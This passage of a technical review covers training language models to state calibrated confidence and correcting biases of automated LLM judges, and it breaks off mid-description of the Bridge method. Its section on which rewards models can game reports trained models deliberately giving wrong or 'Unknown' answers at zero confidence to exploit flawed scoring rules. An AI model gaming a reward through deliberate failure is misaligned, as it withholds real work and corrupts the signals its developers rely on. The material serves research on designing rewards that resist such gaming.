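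The evidence on training with human preferences is thinner. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which learning from human feedback changed the confidence that models stated, even when they got better at their tasks. *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that people comparing two answers often can't check them and prefer the one that sounds surer, so training would reward assurance whether or not the answer is right. However, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models trained with human feedback was often better calibrated than their token probabilities.

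Another possible cause is that the confidence models state doesn't depend on their answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to a method called ADVICE. It would fit the very low sensitivity that Xia and colleagues measured for verbalised confidence. Better models can still be poorly calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models, and several had reasonable accuracy but worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser.

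### A reward for honest confidence

The obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

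reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 0.9 loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 loses only 0.01.

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Its expected value for an answer with probability p of being right is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly, with c equal to p, the chance that its answer is right. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so better answers still get more reward. An answer with a 0.9 chance of being right gets 0.81 on average, and one with a 0.5 chance gets 0.25.

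Without the first term, an honest model would earn −p(1 − p) on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, would then earn 0, as much as an answer certain to be right and more than any honest attempt in between. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. With a logarithmic score, the reward is 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, earns ln 1 = 0. The model would therefore earn more by writing nonsense with confidence 0 than by attempting a hard question.

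The table gives the expected reward for an honest model under five schemes.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
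| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score fails because its penalty is unbounded.

The tests of RLCR used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with only one and a third with neither, so that the model would face real uncertainty. The separate classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

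| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved calibration and discrimination with little loss of accuracy, including on tests it hadn't been trained on. Its discrimination is still modest. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.21, only about a tenth below the 0.235 that a constant forecast at the base rate would get. The average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR on that test, at 0.72. These token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but a correction applied after training could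 have reduced it. RLCR's advantage over them is clearer on the other six tests, where their AUROC was 0.60.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. On unfamiliar tests, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question still often summed to more than 1.

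In a second experiment, with training on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 and the separate classifier had 0.78. RLCR matched the classifier when the model was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, but this variant was less accurate on unrelated tests (43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR).

RLCR has also lowered accuracy by more in other researchers' experiments. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with the correctness-only reward and, separately, with RLCR. Accuracy with RLCR was 2.0 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 points lower for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 points lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These results are consistent with the derivation, which describes the best possible behaviour, not how quickly training reaches it. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that p² is nearly flat for hard questions. Raising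 the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the correctness-only reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's.

In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the method penalises any difference between that confidence and the model's confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, it penalises confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. This recovered 1.7 of the 2.0 lost points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.6 of the 7.4 for Llama, but only 0.1 of the 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. All three models were somewhat better calibrated than with RLCR.

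### Which rewards models can game

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit rewards that favour deliberate failure. They first worked out which reward schemes are safe. A scheme gives f(c) for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. It is safe if a model maximises its expected reward by stating its honest confidence, and if the honest model's expected reward, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), never falls as its probability of being right, p, rises.

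RLCR's reward can be built from the quiz of Kalai and his co-authors. Suppose a model takes the quiz at every threshold t at once, answering wherever its confidence is above t and abstaining elsewhere, and its total is a weighted sum of the results. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weights on the thresholds produce a safe reward, and that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g. Giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t) produces RLCR's two rewards. A right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one loses the integral of 2t over the same range, which is c².

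They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with many different rewards on mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. The table shows the resulting accuracy on some of these sets.

| Reward | Safe in theory? | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | yes | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Brier only | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
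| Correctness and logarithmic score | no | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | no | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| RLCR | yes | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Brier–log hybrid | yes | 32% | 33% | 61% | 19% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. The partly flawed rewards had more selective effects. With a double Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 0.5. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up mainly where it was unsure. With the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 0.65, and accuracy fell further.

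In some of the failures, the model replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues count that as wrong, but many users would prefer it to a bad guess, so the drop in accuracy overstates the harm in those cases. Such replies are harder to defend on DeepMath, where the model gave up on easy questions it could otherwise have answered correctly more than half the time.

A flawed reward doesn't always lead to gaming. On hard BigMath problems, doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy almost not at all, although the model's chance of success was mostly well below 0.5. Tan and colleagues don't establish when gaming occurs. It may depend on whether the model happens to try deliberate failure often enough during training to learn that it earns more reward. They also found that the logarithmic score did no harm when they multiplied it by about 0.19. At that scale, deliberate failure earns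 more reward only when confidence is below about 0.005.

The hybrid in the last row gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It is safe in theory, but accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell from 53% to 33%. The incentive to solve hard problems may be too weak, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, averages 0.15 under this reward, compared with 0.25 under RLCR and 0.5 under a correctness-only reward.

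### Confidence bunched at a few values

A model can learn only from the confidence values it tries during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues argued in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) that this limits every RLCR-type method. Before any confidence training, they sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as for right ones.

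Values that a model rarely states get almost no gradient, which is the signal that tells training how to adjust the model. For each possible confidence value,

gradient = π × (u − J)

where π is the probability that the model states that value, u is the value's expected reward and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.30 with probability 0.01. Under the Brier score, the honest 0.30 is worth 0.42 more than 0.95, but its gradient is only 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. Training usually samples eight responses per question, and at a probability of 0.01 the honest value would appear in any of them only about 8% of the time.

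A model with only high values to choose from can still reduce its average overconfidence by stating, say, 0.80 instead of 0.95 for every answer. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in the training curves of RLCR and two similar methods. ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, but AUROC also fell, from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680. On average, eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 distinct confidence values. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

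Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training (training on fixed examples) that comes before the reinforcement learning and spreads the confidences out. It has four steps:

1. Sample 50 responses to each of 36,915 mathematics questions, and compute each question's success rate q.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with a target of 0.5q + 0.5z, where z is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong.
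3. Select 349 responses for each of 100 target values. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to state the target confidence on all the selected responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answers only of the right ones.

If the target were the success rate q alone, every answer to a question with q = 0.6 would get a target of 0.6, right or wrong, and training would give the model no incentive to look for mistakes in its own work. The mixed target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Its average is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy on the question.

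Equal weights also keep the target at or above 0.5 for every right answer and at or below 0.5 for every wrong one. With a weight of 0.75 on the success rate, a wrong answer to a question with a success rate of 0.9 would get a target of 0.675, while a right answer to a question with a success rate of 0.2 would get 0.40. In a smaller experiment, the AUROC on mathematics after the supervised stage was 0.797 with equal weights, 0.733 with the success rate alone and 0.681 with correctness alone.

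The mixed target makes the training signal less noisy but loses some accuracy about individual answers, a drawback Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. If a model's working shows that its answer to an easy question is certainly wrong, its confidence should be 0, but with q = 0.9 the target is 0.45.

The main results are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests outside the training domain.

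| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.452 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 | 0.292 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 | 0.311 |
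| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 | 0.232 |

Outside mathematics, the supervised stage alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, which means the stated confidence became much more realistic on average. But AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the confidence became less useful for picking out errors. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.713 and cut ECE to 0.182. The supervised stage also overcorrected on easy questions. On GSM8K, school arithmetic problems that the model solved 95% of the time, it raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.306, and RLCR then lowered it to 0.028.

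The combination improved the averages for all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and repeated runs of two of them gave similar results. But the confidence is still weak outside mathematics. A constant forecast at each test's own accuracy would have an average Brier score of about 0.206, better than the 0.232 of the best row in the table. That forecast isn't a practical alternative, because it requires knowing the accuracies in advance, but the comparison shows that the remaining miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than separating right answers from wrong ones lowers it. The method also takes more computation. Sampling the 50 responses per question took about 147 GPU-hours, more than a full run of RLCR.

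### Why AUROC fell in training but rose in the tests

The training curves and the table seem inconsistent. AUROC fell during RLCR training, but in the final tests on mathematics RLCR alone had an AUROC of 0.824, well above the untrained model's 0.719.

Wang and colleagues don't reconcile the two results, but their appendix suggests an explanation. RLCR's training kept only questions whose eight responses included both right and wrong answers, because the other questions teach the model little about correctness. If the curves cover only those responses, they exclude the easiest and hardest questions, which the final tests include. Differences in difficulty between questions can account for much of a pooled AUROC, as the previous section showed.

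Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.95 to questions it always gets right, 100 with confidence 0.05 to questions it always gets wrong, and 100 with confidence 0.5 to questions it gets right half the time. Its AUROC is 0.94 over all 300 answers but 0.5 over the last 100, which are the only ones the filter would keep. RLCR could therefore have become better at separating easy questions from hard ones while getting worse at separating right from wrong answers to questions in between. This could happen even if average confidence changed little between tests, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

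The improvement also varied widely between tests. RLCR alone raised AUROC from 0.761 to 0.941 on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 0.608 to 0.616 on MinervaMath. Three of the eight mathematics tests in the average are AIME papers from different years.

This explanation is an inference. If it is right, the higher AUROC in the final tests is useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert, but it is weaker evidence that the model can detect its own mistakes.

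### Confidence before and after reasoning

CalibSFT combines the difficulty of the question and the correctness of the answer in one number. CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, separates them by having the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The target for the first is the share of sampled responses to the question that are correct, since the model has seen only the question at that point. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each confidence receives a Brier-type reward, and a correct answer receives a separate reward.

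When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the first confidence also bunched at a handful of values and stayed there. Its reward varied little between responses to the same question, so the other rewards outweighed it. They solved this by training the first confidence alone for the initial 100 to 400 of 500 steps.

The researchers compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same 30,000 mathematics problems. CALIBER's figures use the confidence stated after the answer.

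| Method | When the model states confidence | Target | ECE (7B) | AUROC (7B) | ECE (30B) | AUROC (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | after | this answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | after | success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | before | success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | after | half of each | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
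| CALIBER | before and after | one for each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER calibrated the smaller model clearly better than the other methods did, but most of the methods did about equally well on the larger one. The larger model trained with CoCA-lite is a real example of forecaster A, with almost the best ECE in the table but an AUROC close to chance. The mathematics results may make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which stage of each training run to report.

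COREA-lite's target doesn't depend on the individual answer, yet its AUROC is close to the others. Because these AUROCs are pooled, they don't show that training on success rates alone teaches a model to spot its own errors.

A better test of CALIBER's main idea is to swap the targets, so that the first confidence predicts the individual answer and the second predicts the success rate. On mathematics, the swap made little difference to the smaller model's ECE but raised the larger model's from 0.022 to 0.087. It raised both models' ECE on each of three tests outside mathematics, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model on trivia. Its effect on AUROC was small and mixed, so CALIBER's original assignment of targets seems to help calibration more than discrimination.

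The difference between the two confidences also gives some indication of whether the answer is right. Outside mathematics, the smaller model raised its confidence by a modest 5.0 points on average after writing a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one. Both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where they answered about 5% correctly and had ECEs of 0.296 and 0.399.

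### What carries over to new subjects

All these methods worked less well outside the domain they were trained on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation based on ten open models. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would assign to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. The trained prediction had a correlation of 0.73 with this probability, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the models stated in words before training. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured, since the trained prediction was read from the model's internal state rather than stated in words.

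Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with answer consistency, which measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. High consistency usually accompanies high accuracy, because a competent model concentrates its probability on the right option. But consistency is also high when a model puts most of its probability on a wrong option. If it puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of three others, its consistency is 0.88 but its chance of being right is at most 0.01.

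On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the predictions followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for many medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower.

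Models trained on arithmetic made confidence predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains part of the pattern but far from all of it. During training, the models learned to track consistency early and accuracy only later.

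Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how settled its answer to any question is, but has to learn from experience where its settled answers tend to be wrong. That experience helps only on similar questions. Their study covers models small enough for a single GPU and factual questions answered without written reasoning, so the findings may not apply to reasoning models trained with RLCR. Reasoning might help a model catch some settled but wrong answers that it would miss when answering quickly.

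If consistency is what carries over, developers could train models on it directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers measure how consistent the model's answers to each question are, calculate the share of answers that are right at each level of consistency, and train the model to state that share as its confidence. The targets match average accuracy at each level, but a question the model always answers with the same wrong answer gets the same high target as one it always answers correctly.

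## Correcting individual verdicts of automated judges

Developers often can't retrain an automated judge, because many judges are commercial models that belong to other companies, but they can still correct its verdicts afterwards. Judges often make pairwise comparisons, in which the judge reads a question and two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or, in some set-ups, declares a tie. Developers usually check these verdicts against people's choices between the same answers, so "accuracy" here mostly means agreement with people.

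The judge assigns a probability that the first answer is better. At 0.8 it picks the first answer with a confidence of 0.8, and at 0.3 it picks the second with a confidence of 0.7. Developers can get this probability from the normalised probability of the letter A, which stands for the first answer, or ask the judge to state it. If the judge reasons before its verdict, the letter's probability depends on the reasoning it has just written, which might differ on another run. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore sample up to 50 verdicts per comparison from such judges and count how often each one appears.

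### Position, verbosity and family bias

An automated judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias), how long it is (verbosity bias) or because a model from the judge's own family wrote it (family bias). *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines all three as calibration errors within groups of comparisons. A judge is biased in a group if its confidence that the first answer is better differs from the share of cases in which people prefer that answer. The definition applies separately to each band of confidence, as in multicalibration.

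For example, suppose people prefer model X's answers to model Y's 60% of the time, regardless of the order in which they appear. The judge's average confidence in X's answer is 0.75 when that answer comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Its confidence is therefore 0.15 too high in the first group and 0.15 too low in the second, although its overall average of 0.60 is correct. For verbosity, the groups depend on whether the first answer is longer, shorter or equally long, and for family, on which of the answers come from the judge's own family.

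Under this definition, a preference for long answers is not in itself a bias. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time and the judge's confidence in it is 0.7, that confidence needs no correction.

Position bias differs widely between judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The verdict should reverse when the order does, but it failed to do so in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

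The direction of position bias can also vary for a single model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the order affected GPT-4o-mini's verdict in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of them it chose whichever answer came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such comparisons and chose whichever came first in only one. A position correction fitted on one task could therefore make verdicts worse on another.

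### Asking in both orders

The simplest correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and average the two confidences. Suppose an unbiased judge would have 0.60 confidence that X's answer is better, but position bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The biased judge then gives X's answer 0.80 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes second, which average to 0.58. Averaging the log-odds instead and converting the result back to a probability gives exactly 0.60.

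Many developers look only at the verdicts and count a conflict between the two orders as a tie. In this example, that would discard the judge's slight preference for X's answer. With a judge like Llama-3-8B, at most a quarter of the comparisons would keep a clear winner.

Asking twice doubles the cost, however. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, instead learn a correction from a sample of comparisons and apply it to the rest. They show the judge each sampled pair in three layouts and record the probability of the letter A each time:

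- s₀: an answer comes first and has the label A.
- s₁: the same answer comes second but keeps the label A.
- s₂: the same answer comes second with the label B, so A now belongs to the other answer.

An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁ and s₀ + s₂ = 1. The method looks for a function g that brings the judge's probabilities as close to this as possible, by minimising

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

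The first two terms measure inconsistency. A function that turns every probability into 0.5 would make both zero, but it would also erase the information in the judge's probabilities. The last term prevents this by rewarding a difference between the two answers. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

They also require that g never reverse the order of two probabilities. Like the uniform corrections described earlier, such a function can't add information, but it can move the point at which a verdict changes. Suppose s₀ is 0.8 and s₂ is 0.6, so the judge favours label A in both layouts. The function might lower 0.8 to 0.65 and 0.6 to 0.35, so that A wins only if the judge gives it a probability above about 0.7.

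CalibraEval needs no human labels. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 comparisons, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 65.8% to 68.1% and that of ChatGPT from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's consistency was already high and improved little. For ChatGPT, fitting the function on a tenth of the data gave more than 85% of the improvement. Merely telling the judges to avoid position bias lowered average consistency for five of the six models.

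A judge can choose the same wrong answer in every layout, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. Swapping the answers doesn't change which is longer or which model wrote each, so neither method is designed to correct verbosity or family bias.

### Length control and the signal it removes

The best-known correction for verbosity bias comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a ranking in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's verdicts from three terms:

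P(model wins) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function keeps very large differences from dominating, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The other terms cover the model's general strength and how hard each instruction is. After fitting the formula, the method sets d to 0 to predict the verdict as if both answers were equally long. If the model and instruction terms add up to 0.4 and φ and d are both 1, setting d to 0 lowers the predicted confidence from 0.76 to 0.60.

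Length control made the ranking much harder to manipulate. Asking one GPT-4 model for short or detailed answers had moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but with length control the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

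However, longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of a group of comparisons, and the judge's confidence in it is always 0.8. If the formula removes the judge's whole preference as length bias, it replaces 0.8 with 0.5. The Brier score then worsens from 0.22 to 0.25, because an overestimate of 0.1 has become an underestimate of 0.2. Replacing 0.8 with 0.7 would have improved the score to 0.21, but that requires knowing how often people prefer the longer answer.

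In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared length control with human votes. They gave GPT-4 different instructions about style and measured how often the resulting answers beat its ordinary ones.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate with people | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
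| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was within about 5 points of the human votes in every row. Length control moved it further away each time and made answers that people preferred two times in three appear no better than the ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues explain that longer answers tend to contain more information, which people value.

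The two studies are compatible because the correlation of 0.98 covers a ranking of many models, some of which may have gained places through length, whereas the table covers different styles of answer from a single model. Length control makes sense for a ranking that developers might try to manipulate, but it is a poor way to predict which of two answers a person would choose. It also fails if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's because, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, there is then no evidence of how the model would do at equal length.

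Hu and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. The judge's win rates then came within about 1 percentage point of people's, but the human win rates changed too. Concise answers won 29.6% of these comparisons instead of 10.8%, so the new method measures quality at a given length rather than people's overall preference.

Instructions to a judge can remove useful information in a similar way. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had added citations or source labels. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time on one set of questions. Strict instructions to ignore citations solved this problem, but they also led judges to call ties in many of a separate set of 100 pairs where the plain answer supported the same conclusion more completely. Two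 annotators had both preferred the plain answer in 91 of those pairs. The judges still recognised clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test of correctness alone would not have revealed the loss. Removing the citations before asking for a verdict preserved at least 96.5% of the preferences for the better answer.

### CaLLM: correcting many biases at once

CaLLM, which *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* introduced in October 2026, uses human labels to learn how far each kind of verdict needs correcting. It starts from the judge's verbalised confidence and an embedding of each answer (a list of numbers that represents its content and style). The main tests used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge and took the embeddings from its hidden states. The procedure has four steps:

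1. Subtract one answer's embedding from the other's, which removes what the two have in common.
2. Compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers, and add the judge's confidence.
3. Run a multicalibration program called MCGrad, which uses decision trees to search these inputs for regions where the judge's confidence differs from people's choices, and corrects it there.
4. Apply the learned corrections to new comparisons.

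The program doesn't need labels showing which comparisons are long, short or from the judge's family. The paper proves an upper limit on the remaining bias in any group. Roughly speaking, the limit is low if the inputs reveal either which comparisons belong to the group or where the judge goes wrong.

A correction can change accuracy only by moving a confidence across 0.5, because otherwise the verdict stays the same. Suppose CaLLM reverses 10 of 100 verdicts and gives each new choice a confidence of 0.6. If that confidence is calibrated, 6 of the 10 new verdicts are right, compared with 4 of the old ones, so accuracy rises by 2 points. The paper proves the general rule:

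change in accuracy ≥ Γ − ζ

Γ is the sum of |2f − 1| over the reversed verdicts, where f is the corrected confidence, divided by the total number of comparisons. In the example, Γ is 10 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.02. The other term, ζ, is the largest loss of accuracy that the remaining miscalibration could cause. Accuracy must rise if Γ is larger than ζ. The proof requires the corrected confidences to be approximately calibrated among the reversed verdicts themselves, and calibration on average over all comparisons is not enough.

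The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets. They kept comparisons with the same prompt together so that no prompt appeared in both the fitting and test data. Log loss is the logarithmic score from earlier sections, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of labels | Accuracy before and after | Log loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | which answer is more helpful | 63%, 69% | 0.73, 0.57 |
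| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | users' votes | 63%, 68% | 0.76, 0.60 |
| PPE | 10,200 | users' votes | 64%, 67% | 0.74, 0.61 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | checked correctness | 86%, 93% | 0.36, 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | experts' votes | 79%, 81% | 0.49, 0.41 |

On average, accuracy rose by about 4.6 points and log loss fell by about 24%. The researchers measured each bias by the largest calibration error in any group of that kind. The table below gives the median reduction in this error across the datasets. The first row gives the best result for each bias among four earlier methods, including averaging over both orders, CalibraEval and length control. The Platt scaling row is calculated from figures in the paper's appendix.

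| Correction | Position | Verbosity | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 36% | 22% | 31% |
| Platt scaling | 57% | 21% | 37% |
| CaLLM | 64% | 60% | 46% |

Platt scaling is the fairer comparison, because it also learns from human labels. It uses no information about position or family, yet it achieves most of CaLLM's reduction in both errors, probably because much of the original error was plain overconfidence. On ArenaExpl, the uncorrected judge's error was 16.11% for position, for family and even for randomly chosen groups, which suggests that one general fault produced all three figures. But on PKU, Platt scaling reduced the verbosity error only from 22.5% to 18.6%, while CaLLM reduced it to 5.6%.

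Platt scaling also accounts for some of the other improvements. It lowered log loss by about 15% on average, and CaLLM's accuracy was about 3 points higher than Platt scaling's, rather than 4.6. CaLLM's extra accuracy may not come only from removing bias, because with tens of thousands of labels the program may also learn what people like directly from the embeddings. A model trained on the embeddings without the judge's confidence would show how much the judge contributes.

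CaLLM also worked with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, where it had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and bias. Embeddings from a separate small model worked too, so developers can use the method with commercial judges whose hidden states they can't see. Verbosity errors were somewhat higher with these embeddings.

Some errors fell further when the researchers named known biases by adding each comparison's position, length and family groups to the inputs. The verbosity error fell from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE. The position error on RewardBench fell from 6.9% to 4.7%, so CaLLM did better than averaging over both orders (6.1%). Family errors barely changed. It therefore makes sense for developers to name the biases they already suspect and let the program search for others.

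CaLLM can't reliably correct a bias that its inputs don't capture, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups. For a named bias, the limit on the remaining error grows with the square root of the group's rarity, so it is ten times higher for a group a hundred times rarer. CaLLM is also less effective on small datasets such as MT-Bench, where it reduced the position error only from 15.9% to 13.4% and left the family error almost unchanged.

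### Bridge: a statistical model for small labelled sets

Maia Polo and colleagues published a method called Bridge in August 2025 that can work with as few as 20 human labels. It assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but that the judge stretches the scale and reacts differently to certain features:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × X

X holds measured features such as the difference in length, and γ says how much more the judge likes each feature than people do. When there are only two possible verdicts, the judge's score is the log-odds of its confidence. To correct a verdict, Bridge solves the equation for the human score:

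human score = (judge's score − γ × X) / β

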